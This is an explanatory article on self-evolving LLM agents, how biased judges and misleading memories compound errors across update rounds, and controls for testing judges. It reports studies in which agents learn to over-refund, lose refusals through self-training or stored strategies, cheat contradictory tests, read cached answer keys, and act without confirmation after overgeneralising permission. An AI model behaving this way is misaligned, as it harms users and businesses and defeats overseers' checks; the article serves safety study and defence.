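# Keeping Self-Evolving LLM Agents from Compounding Their Own Errors

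## What a self-evolving agent loop is and what can go wrong in it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that takes a request, calls tools such as a database search or a code interpreter, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. Most agents stay as their builders left them. A self-evolving agent durably changes its own weights (the numbers in the model that determine how it responds), memory, tools or workflow in response to feedback, without a human approving each change.

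Companies now sell this as a feature. In October 2026 the enterprise-software firm Kore.ai launched Autoloop, which keeps tuning business agents after they go live (Riley, *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents*, 2026). The attraction is that nobody has to read thousands of transcripts and work out by hand what to fix. But if nobody reads them, the next version of the agent is only as good as the feedback that shaped it.

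### One round, followed through

For example, a shop might run a customer-service agent. Customers rate each conversation from one to five stars, and the agent stores short lessons from the conversations that went well.

A customer writes that a kettle came a week late. The agent looks up the order, apologises and refunds the delivery charge. This is the attempt, and the customer's five-star rating is the score. The proposer, the component that drafts changes to the agent, then reads the conversation and the rating and writes a candidate lesson: if a parcel is late, offer to refund the delivery charge straight away. The proposer can be as simple as another call to the same language model. A rule called the gate decides whether a proposed change stays. The shop uses a crude gate that accepts any lesson that is short, doesn't repeat an old one, and comes from a conversation rated at least four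 stars. This lesson passes and goes into memory. The next morning, another customer writes about a late parcel, the agent retrieves the lesson and acts on it, and that conversation gets a rating too. One pass through the loop (attempt, score, propose, accept or reject) is a round, and the agent reuses lessons from earlier rounds in later ones.

Suppose another customer complains about a scratch that the shop's policy does not cover. The agent refunds the item anyway, and the customer leaves five stars. The same steps now produce the lesson that refunds earn good ratings. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same case to illustrate "misevolution", or self-evolution that drifts into undesirable or harmful behaviour. In its example, a service agent that has linked refunds with praise starts offering them to people who never asked. No component of the shop's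 loop malfunctioned. The customer rated the service honestly, and the gate applied its rule correctly. But the shop measured how pleased customers were, when it wanted them treated fairly at a reasonable cost.

The shop's design has a second, less obvious weakness. It never checks whether the agent does better with the new lesson than without it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into five stages: bootstrap, when builders set the starting state and its limits; propose; evaluate, when the proposed change is scored; commit, when the change becomes part of the agent; and serve, when the changed agent works with users and gathers new experience. The shop skips the evaluate stage, because its stars score a conversation rather than the change.

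### The update rule

Shao and colleagues write one round as a single equation:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), with θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

Here θ (theta) is everything about the agent that can change, as it is before the round. The trajectory τ (tau) is the full record of the attempt, an alternating series of situations and actions. The feedback r may be a number, such as a star rating, or a written critique. The function f takes all three and returns θ′, the agent after the round, so it covers the work of both the proposer and the gate. In the kettle case, τ is the conversation, r is five stars, and θ′ is the same model, tools and workflow with one more line in memory. If the gate had rejected the lesson, θ′ would equal θ.

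Over many tasks the rule repeats, θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), so round 4 starts from the θ that round 3 produced. The builder tries to choose f to maximize the sum of a utility u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks. That sum reflects what the owner wants only to the extent that the feedback and the record of the task capture it, so a loop can score very well on its objective while the agent gets worse at its job.

The f in the equation need not be outside the agent and fixed by its builders. Lin and colleagues point out that parts of f can be components of θ, and *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a working system whose agents write modified versions of themselves and in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. For an operator, the first thing to ask is whether the agent can rewrite any of f, because any safety rule in the part it can rewrite can change too.

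### The four things that can change

Changing the model means retraining its weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code-editor company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from live use, turns users' reactions into reward signals and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites to check for regressions, which are losses of an ability or a safe behaviour that an earlier version had, and deploys it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

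Memory is what the agent stores between sessions and reads later. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing memories, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the store. Lin and colleagues also treat the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every task, as memory.

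Tools are functions an agent can call, and an agent can write new ones. It can also store skills, which are reusable written instructions or pieces of code distilled from its past work. Hermes Agent, an open-source system, keeps its skills as folders of documents and scripts. According to Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation, the Hermes system prompt instructs the agent to save a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, found a way past an error, or received a correction from the user. The agent can later patch or delete the skills it saved. Lin and colleagues group text that the model only reads with memory and code that it runs with tools, so a Hermes skill, which may contain both, can fall into both categories.

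The workflow around the model determines which calls happen and in what order, what goes into the context, and which components check others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) presents an agent that rewrites its entire harness, the source code that runs it, including its prompt, tool definitions and execution control. The only fixed layer is an interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run.

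*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) still uses this four-way division to sort the field. The division is also useful in practice because the four differ in how easily an operator can undo a change. Deleting a bad line from a memory file takes a moment, but Lin and colleagues note that weight changes cannot be undone as precisely. An operator can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards the good lessons along with the bad one.

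### What counts as self-evolving

Lin and colleagues set three conditions, all of which must hold. The first is directed optimisation, which means that some explicit or implicit signal of success guides the changes. The second is persistence, which means that the changes outlast the session and affect later behaviour. The third is autonomy, which means that the agent itself decides when and what to change. People may set outer limits, but they don't approve each step.

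An agent that saves every conversation and searches them later does not count as self-evolving. Its memory persists and needs no approval, but no signal of success selects what it stores. Such an agent can still be harmful, because a store of every conversation is full of private data. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings, does not count either. Its tuning had a direction and lasting effects, but people ran it.

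A single setting can determine whether an agent meets the autonomy condition. Anthropic lets a developer choose whether dreaming updates memory automatically or holds its changes for review. According to Nous Research, Hermes by default writes skills without approval, even from a background review after the conversation, but a setting can make every write wait for a person's approval. So two companies can run the same product while only one has a self-evolving agent. Composer is harder to classify because Cursor's engineers built the training schedule, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each version.

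*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses similar criteria but sets no strict cut-off, because in 2025 evolution without any human intervention was still an aspiration. It describes a range from "proto-evolution", such as a prompt that improves through feedback, to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves. The stricter test is more useful for questions of safety because it identifies the systems in which a bad change can take effect before anyone has seen it.

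### Where the feedback comes from

A verifier is a fixed program, such as a test suite or a format check, that grades output without relying on a language model's judgment. In the shop, a verifier could confirm that no refund exceeds the price paid. It applies the same rule every time, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. However, it can only check requirements that someone can write down as rules.

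Users give feedback through ratings and through what they do next. Cursor, for example, tracks whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. These signals are valuable because they come from people with a real task at stake. They can also be slow, and Jackson and colleagues expect them to become less frequent, though clearer, as agents work alone for longer. They also measure satisfaction, which was the problem in the scratched-item case.

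A judge is a language model that grades the agent's outputs or its proposed changes. Anthropic offers one called outcomes. The developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader applies it in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the grade. If the work doesn't meet the rubric, the agent tries again. Here the judge improves only the current answer. It becomes part of a self-evolving loop when its grades determine what the agent keeps for later tasks.

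Most builders would presumably choose the verifier if they could, but many tasks have no reference answer, meaning an agreed correct output to compare against. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and code, which have objective criteria of correctness, from non-verifiable ones, such as open-ended conversation. Simple rules can't check even some verifiable tasks, because recognizing that two differently written answers are equivalent takes reasoning. A judge can handle both kinds of task. It compares the response with a reference answer when there is one, and otherwise has only the task, the response and its own standard of quality to go on.

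Training against verifiers has worked well for reasoning tasks, but it does not carry over easily to work whose quality no program can check directly, as Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). For such work, either a judge or a reward model (a model trained to output a score) has to supply the signal. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents, a judge is the most practical source of feedback where correct answers are scarce or hard to parse.

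*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that no judge should have the final say in a loop that rewrites an agent's prompts, but Wahi still relied on model judgments. Wahi ran such loops on agents for contract review and similar work. Because contract edits are free-form text, each test case states what a good edit must achieve, and a judge decides whether the edit achieves it. For a separate benchmark of code quality, senior engineers scored 15 code directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi admits that this puts a language model in the position the paper warns against, but says that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

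### The risks, and the controls in working order

None of the four main risks needs an attacker, though someone who can feed the loop crafted conversations can make each of them worse.

A bias in the feedback can grow from round to round because it biases the agent's behaviour, which then produces the experience that the agent learns from in the next round.

A self-evolving agent can leak private data, because a lesson drawn from one customer's conversation may carry that customer's details into another customer's. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns of the same risk with judges that keep records.

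A judge that consistently errs toward passing marks some failures as successes (false passes), and the loop then stores those failures as examples to follow.

The last risk is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a coding model that splits its code into artificially small functions because they score better on a complexity metric.

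An operator meets the controls roughly in this order:

1. Test the judge against cases with known answers before the loop relies on it.
2. Close off the ways to score without doing the work, and plant canary cases, test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a pass reveals cheating.
3. Filter what the agent learns from, so that doubtful conversations and false passes do not turn into lessons.
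4. Measure bias from round to round, since a lean too small to notice in one update may add up over fifty.
5. Keep private data out of memories, skills and training sets, where it is much harder to remove later.
6. Gate each update by comparing the changed agent with the old one, partly on a held-out set, test cases that neither the agent nor the proposer ever sees.
7. Audit the loop while it runs. This requires a record of each change's lineage, meaning the earlier changes it came from, as well as a way to roll back and a named person who answers for the result.

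## Working out how errors compound from round to round

According to Wahi, a biased evaluator used once gives a wrong number, but an optimiser that targets its scores moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the shop's owner asks a judge to grade last month's conversations, and the judge gives half a point too much to any reply with a long apology. The monthly average comes out too high, but the agent answers customers the next day exactly as it did before. If the loop uses the same judge to choose between candidate lessons, the error carries into later rounds. Lessons that lengthen apologies score higher, so the agent stores them and its replies earn higher grades. The next round then starts from an agent that already apologises at length.

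How bad this gets depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent.

### Noise and persistent bias

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats every judgment as true quality plus two errors. The first, occasion noise, is chance variation that differs each time the same judge grades the same answer. The second, persistent bias, depends on features of the answer, such as its length or tone, and recurs whenever those features appear.

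Averaging several grades shrinks the noise. It shrinks the bias only as far as the judges differ from one another. If each judge's bias has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' biases, then for k judges

variance of the average bias = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The bracketed term never falls below ρ, however many judges the operator adds. Arbuzov considers twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9. Together they remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their noise drops to 0.29 times that of a single judge. The panel's grades are therefore much steadier than one judge's but almost as biased. Language models trained on the same data are likely to have similarly correlated biases.

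Noise still causes trouble in a loop because the loop picks the highest score instead of averaging over candidates. Among candidates of similar merit, the highest score tends to go to the one whose score chance raised most. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 held-out items. The loop's own score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

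In theory, noise alone can make an agent worse. Hu and Tang show that if every proposal is slightly harmful and the loop accepts whatever scores higher, some bad proposals get through by luck, and performance falls even though each accepted change looks like a gain. Most proposals in their exploratory runs were harmful, with only 4 to 39% improving on the current version after the first rewrite. But the predicted decline did not appear in the main study, whose design they had fixed in advance. On banking queries with 16 items, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The noise there mainly produced false gains, and a larger test set removed most of them, but it does not correct a bias that the judge applies to every item.

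### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and describe no real system. In each round a loop drafts 10 candidate versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates differ in two independent traits, each with a standard deviation of 1 around the current version. Substance is how well the agent solves the customer's problem. Style is how polished and effusive its replies are. Each unit of style takes 1 point off real quality, because the padding buries the answer. The judge assesses real quality correctly but then adds 3 points for each unit of style. So:

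quality = substance − style

score = quality + 3 × style = substance + 2 × style

1. Find the spread of the scores. Variances of independent traits add up, so the variance is 1² + 2² = 5 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.
2. Find the winner's score. The best of 10 random draws lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (Hu and Tang give 1.03 for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16.) The winner therefore scores 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 3.4 points above the current version.
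3. Split that lead between the two traits. Style accounts for four fifths of the variance and so for four fifths of the lead, which is about 2.75 points, or 1.38 units of style. Substance accounts for the other 0.69 points.
4. Work out real quality. It changes by 0.69 − 1.38 = −0.69, a loss of about 0.7 points.

The next round's candidates are variations on this winner, so the same thing happens again. After five rounds, the score has risen by about 17 points and quality has fallen by about 3.4.

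The table compares this judge with others over a single round. In the first three rows, style affects neither the score nor the quality. The random error in the second row has a standard deviation of 3, which is as large as the style bonus.

| Judge | Winner's score | Winner's real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Random error | +4.9 | +0.5 |
| Random error, nine gradings averaged | +2.2 | +1.1 |
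| Style bonus of 3, style costs 1 | +3.4 | −0.7 |
| Style bonus of 3, style costs 1, nine gradings averaged | +3.4 | −0.7 |

Without the style bonus and the loss of quality that comes with it, quality rises by 1.5 points a round. Random error slows the improvement but does not reverse it, and grading the winner again can reveal the error. If a candidate won by luck, its lead drops on average from 4.9 points to 0.5 when the judge regrades it, whereas a candidate that won on style keeps the same 3.4-point lead.

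An agent can improve even when its judge is biased. If the judge adds b points per unit of style, the score is substance + (b − 1) × style, and the winner gains b − 1 units of style for every unit of substance. Its quality then changes by 2 − b for every unit of substance gained, so the agent improves when b is below 2, stays the same when b is 2, and gets worse when b is above 2. An operator therefore needs to know both how strongly the judge rewards a trait and how much that trait harms the work.

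Real loops are less regular than this. A style bonus would probably level off, later candidates might vary less, and a good gate could reject all ten. But an operator who watches only the judge's score would see a steady rise of 3.4 points a round and no sign of trouble. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns against using the same judge to drive the updates and report the results.

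Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring outputs more likely, though it does so by changing the weights, without an explicit list of ten candidates. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that such training favours models that track what the grader rewards, because doing so earns a high reward under almost any reward function.

### Two failures in working loops

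Wahi's September 2026 field report covers several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production, with ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Wahi lists eleven ways the score went wrong and groups them by source: the judge, the scoring software, the reference labels, and the optimiser (the model that rewrote the prompts) exploiting the score.

One failure began with an incorrect label. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a program converted their feedback into reference answers. The program searched each record for a particular string and recorded "no violation" if the string was missing, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation. An agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore entered the suite as compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge compared its report with the label and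 marked it as a false alarm. The optimiser traced this supposed failure to the agent's tax rules and deleted them. The agent's score went up, but it could no longer detect missing tax clauses.

The other failure came from an early prototype in which the loop tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, trying to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings. The scoring software could not parse it and, without reporting an error, filled in a 3 for every quality. These 3s were closer on average to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The gate promoted the emptied prompt as the best version so far, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

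In a one-off evaluation, these faults would have produced one misgraded contract and one meaningless set of ratings. Neither fault was a judge bias in the usual sense, so testing the judge alone would not have found them. The loops also exploited weaknesses that nobody had given them, and some agents read cached answer keys. Rewriting a judge's rubric did little to make the judge more reliable.

The report is good evidence that these failures happen outside the laboratory, but weak evidence of how often they happen. Wahi collected the failures while pursuing other goals, used a single model family, ran each measurement once, and cannot release the systems. Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases. One full optimisation run on the largest suite, which had 100 cases, triggered no safeguards.

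### When the score leaves safety out

Even an accurate score can cause harm if it leaves something out. If a loop scores only task completion, the agent gets no credit for refusing a dangerous request, and a change that weakens refusals isn't penalized. In a study published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Shao and colleagues tested how safety changes in such loops by varying one part of the agent at a time.

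To study changes to the model's weights, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and trains on its own attempts to solve them. They trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for 200 steps and checked every ten steps how often the model responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. That rate drifted downward throughout training. Shao and colleagues found the same decline in every self-trained model they tested before and after self-training, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

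*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) supports the finding with models that were much safer to begin with. Three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests before self-training and about 70 to 75% after 500 steps of it. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The paper predicts that longer training would do further damage, but its own curves had levelled off by step 500.

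In the memory experiment, Shao and colleagues built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it work through ordinary software-repair tasks for three rounds, distilling strategies from its attempts without changing its weights. They then asked it to write harmful code, once without the strategies and once with them in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals recovered only to 66.9%.

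The workflow experiment comes closest to the worked example. Over 20 iterations, an optimiser rearranged an agent's workflow to solve more programming exercises. The workflow began as a single step that wrote an answer and ended as three independent attempts followed by a step that combined them or chose between them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, though nothing in this design looks unsafe. Shao and colleagues traced part of the cause to the last step, which favoured the more detailed answer. That preference helps on programming exercises, but it made the agent more dangerous on harmful requests. When the request was for malware, one attempt might only print a message that simulated contact with an attacker's server, while another wrote code that made the connection, and the workflow chose the second because it was more complete.

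Shao and colleagues also tested the refund problem directly. They wrote 40 short histories in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which some shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models did so without the memories. In one medical case, an agent whose past patients had appreciated reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the test shows that models act on misleading memories but not how often such memories arise.

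In a longer simulation, a service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and from then on linked refunds with high ratings. Each check used only ten queries, so the timing and size of the collapse are rough estimates. Still, the pattern differs from the slow decline in self-training, and an operator who finds nothing wrong at round 50 can't assume the agent will still be safe at round 60.

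This evidence doesn't show that the content of the memories is to blame, because a longer prompt might distract a model from its safety training whatever the prompt contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents on seven models collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions. The rate rose on every model. In one web test, it rose from 17% to 22% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 48% to 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of equal length, the rates were 17% and 49%, almost the same as at the start.

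Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that nearly all the memories describe how to carry on and complete a task, and hardly any describe when to stop. Each memory was harmless by itself, but retrieving more of them at a time made the agents less safe. No model returned to its original level of safety as the loop continued. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

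### The Alignment Tipping Process

The service agent's collapse resembles a general process that *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes. At first, an agent's training governs what it does. Then the agent breaks a rule or skips a step, gets a better result, and carries the record of that success into its next decision. Each success makes another deviation more likely, until recent feedback outweighs training. The paper studies how this happens when an agent learns from its own rewards and when agents copy each other.

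To test the first route, they gave agents mathematics problems to solve either with a coding tool, which cost 0.7 units, or by reasoning without it, which cost 0.2. Easy problems rarely needed the tool, but hard ones often did. The agents worked through up to five easy problems, kept the record in their context, and then faced hard problems. The table shows how often the agents used the tool on the hard problems and how many they solved. DPO and GRPO are two training methods that Han and colleagues had used to encourage suitable tool use.

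| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The extra training gave the agents a better start, but after five rounds both trained versions solved fewer hard problems than the untrained one. The feedback in this experiment was correct, since skipping the tool was the better choice on easy problems. The agents went wrong because the easy problems did not represent the work that came later. The word "tipping" is a little strong for these results, because tool use with GRPO fell steadily each round, from 57% to 41%, 33%, 27%, 22% and 17%.

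The evidence for a tipping point is better where agents learn from each other. In one experiment, eight agents decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the other agents kept what they had. When success required only two or four colluders, early successes drew in the rest, even when the agents had been trained against collusion. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same feedback can therefore pull a group back towards its training, depending on whether early collusion succeeds.

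Training also held up in a six-round bargaining game where agents had to push a shared value in an assigned direction. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini broke their instructions more often as the rounds went on, while the DPO-trained version kept violations low. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer only limited protection, and the bargaining result suggests that how much they protect depends on the task. All of these experiments used small or older models in games with explicit payoffs, over six rounds at most.

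### How far the results carry over to current models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might handle misleading experience better. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents wrote notes during harmless sessions and then used those notes in new sessions. In one experiment, a user told the agent during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent later faced high-stakes tasks in which it should have checked with the user before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely 66 to 81% of the time and Opus 35 to 58%.

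Part of the problem comes from the notes themselves. Of the 599 notes that Liang and colleagues rated, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. The agent turned a remark about one file into a general rule, and later sessions started from that rule, so the error compounded with no judge involved.

Newer models were not reliably safer. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions on legitimate repairs of outdated software tests, then took on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that passing them required cheating. The notes raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for the newer Claude Opus 4.8, from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, rose only from 18% to 19%. But other notes did mislead Fable 5. After sessions with users who had suffered from overly kind feedback,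 it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, whereas no model had done so in more than 4% without notes.

Given these results, it is hard to dismiss the earlier ones as a problem of old models. They don't show how fast errors grow in a deployed agent, because Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, kept them short, and tested mostly one family of models. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar carry-over through stored skills, although its agents had also received malicious tasks.

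Some loops stay stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts over 54 runs, with no external score to pursue. The values in the prompts, such as honesty and clarity, persisted throughout, even in a run where GPT-4o made about a hundred revisions. The two Claude models always chose to stop. These results suggest that repeated self-modification need not cause drift when there is no such score. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment became less safe without any change to its stated values.

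*Enmo Safety* (2026) kept an outside score that included safety. Its loop ran for seven rounds on Claude Haiku 4.5, and its gate counted both unsafe actions and unnecessary refusals. The gate accepted two changes and rejected others, including two that would have made the agent less safe. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3% to 26.7%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 1.1% to zero, a difference of one case out of about 90. Both figures come from the same cases that the gate used to choose the changes, so they may be overstated in the way Hu and Tang measured.

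## Testing the judge before the loop relies on it

In the worked example, the judge gave higher scores for style, and an operator couldn't tell this from the scores. Before the first round, an operator can check for such errors by having the judge score work whose quality people have already agreed on. The shop could take 200 past conversations, have two staff members mark each one as handled well or badly, and see where the judge disagrees with them.

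### Human labels and two error rates

The cases should come from the agent's own work and include plenty of failures, because false passes can only occur on failures. The two people should label the cases separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. How often they agree shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), two people checked a model's answers to questions about videos and agreed on about 85% of them.

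The operator then works out two rates:

false-pass rate = failures the judge passes ÷ all failures

false-failure rate = successes the judge fails ÷ all successes

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between them. Ahmad and colleagues kept 200 answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt, each showing an answer with the verdict "yes" or "no". The human consensus accepted 113 of the 200 answers and rejected 87.

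| Examples in the judge's prompt | Answers accepted | False passes | False failures | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 116 | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 111 | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 110 | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 172 | 66 | 7 | 73 |

The judge given mostly "yes" examples passed 66 of the 87 bad answers (76%), even though it made fewer total errors than one of the balanced judges. On a second collection of videos, the same examples raised its acceptance rate to about 20 percentage points above the human rate. Mostly "no" examples did not have the opposite effect, perhaps because the judge already tended to accept answers.

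The evidence is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues used one small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with a single set of examples at each skew, and the mostly "yes" set also had a different mix of question types. Still, it is easy to use equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples and average the results over several sets. A loop that fills its judge's prompt with examples from successful conversations would move towards the bottom row of the table.

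The test also needs enough failures. A judge that passes 10% of failures would still catch all 30 in a test about 4% of the time, so a clean result on 30 gives little information about false-pass rates below 10%. And a judge can't be measured reliably on the cases used to tune it. Wahi tuned the prompt for a code-quality judge on 15 directories until the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

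### Four errors to look for

Leniency means passing work, or scoring it highly, because it looks competent. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. It had mistaken a flaw for a strength rather than overlooked it, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

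A judge may also prefer its own outputs. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. Something similar happens when an agent assesses its own changes. In one of Park and Choi's runs, an agent added a customer testimonial to a sign-up page, declared that it would bring in more users, and kept it, but sign-ups fell by six.

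A judge that misranks the severity of faults is harder to spot, because it may still detect every fault. One of Wahi's contract clauses tied the customer to an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and also contained a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for missing the semicolon.

The fourth error is matching wording too rigidly. An agent and a human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewer wrote that the clause belonged in another type of contract, while the agent wrote that the contractor could not control revenue. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. An optimiser can learn to add such phrases without improving the work.

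In these cases, leniency and self-preference produced false passes, and the other two produced false failures. False failures are also harmful because they lead the proposer to change something that was already right, as when Wahi's loop deleted its tax rules.

### Planting known defects

Human labels take time to collect and may not include a rare fault at all. Defect injection addresses both problems by adding one known fault to a good output and checking whether the judge rejects it. The shop could take a well-handled conversation and raise the refund above the price paid, or insert another customer's address.

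The judge should also grade the clean original, because a judge that rejects both versions hasn't detected the fault. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) used such pairs to test 31 automatic detectors of faults in skill files, and each detector flagged only the faulty file. Planted faults tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

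A cruder version of this test replaces the whole output. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) used a judge to label which pieces of content survived when an agent rewrote its skills. A second judge gave the same label on about 90% of the first set of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because two models can make the same mistake. Stronger evidence came from replacing a rewritten skill with one written for a different task, so that no content should have survived. Two judges wrongly labeled only 1.3% and 1.5% of the pieces as surviving.

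An operator can also test the judge with changes that should not affect the score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges by changing how answers were presented but not their factual content. The changes included putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, or adding that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. An unbiased judge would give the same average score with and without the addition, but these judges' averages changed, and negative cues lowered scores more than positive cues raised them.

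Xu and colleagues also trained a simple predictor of when a cue would lower the score, using models whose internal activity they could read. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it ranked an affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. Operators who rent a judge through an outside service usually can't read its internal activity, but they can run the swaps.

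Someone should also read a sample of the planted defects before trusting the rates they yield. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a study of Turkish and English answers, describes a corpus in which a length limit cut one model's deliberately false answers down to a few words. The broken items produced a statistically robust 32-point effect unrelated to the question under study.

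Verifiers need testing too, because a test suite that misses a type of bug will pass code with that bug every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) sampled solutions from models before training and looked for wrong ones that the suite accepted. These predicted fairly well where training would later reward false passes, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 across three model families.

### How false passes keep bad skills alive

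Many self-evolving agents retire, or remove, skills that don't help, but they can only do this if they can see those skills fail. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the judge fails to report these failures. They used a fixed scoring program to get the true results, then corrupted its verdicts in controlled ways. They tested this mainly on a report-writing agent with no reference answers, and checked the results on code generation.

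Retirement kept working when the added errors were symmetric, so that passes were as likely to become failures as failures were to become passes. When the added errors were false passes, retirement stopped working past a sharp threshold, and no amount of additional data restored it.

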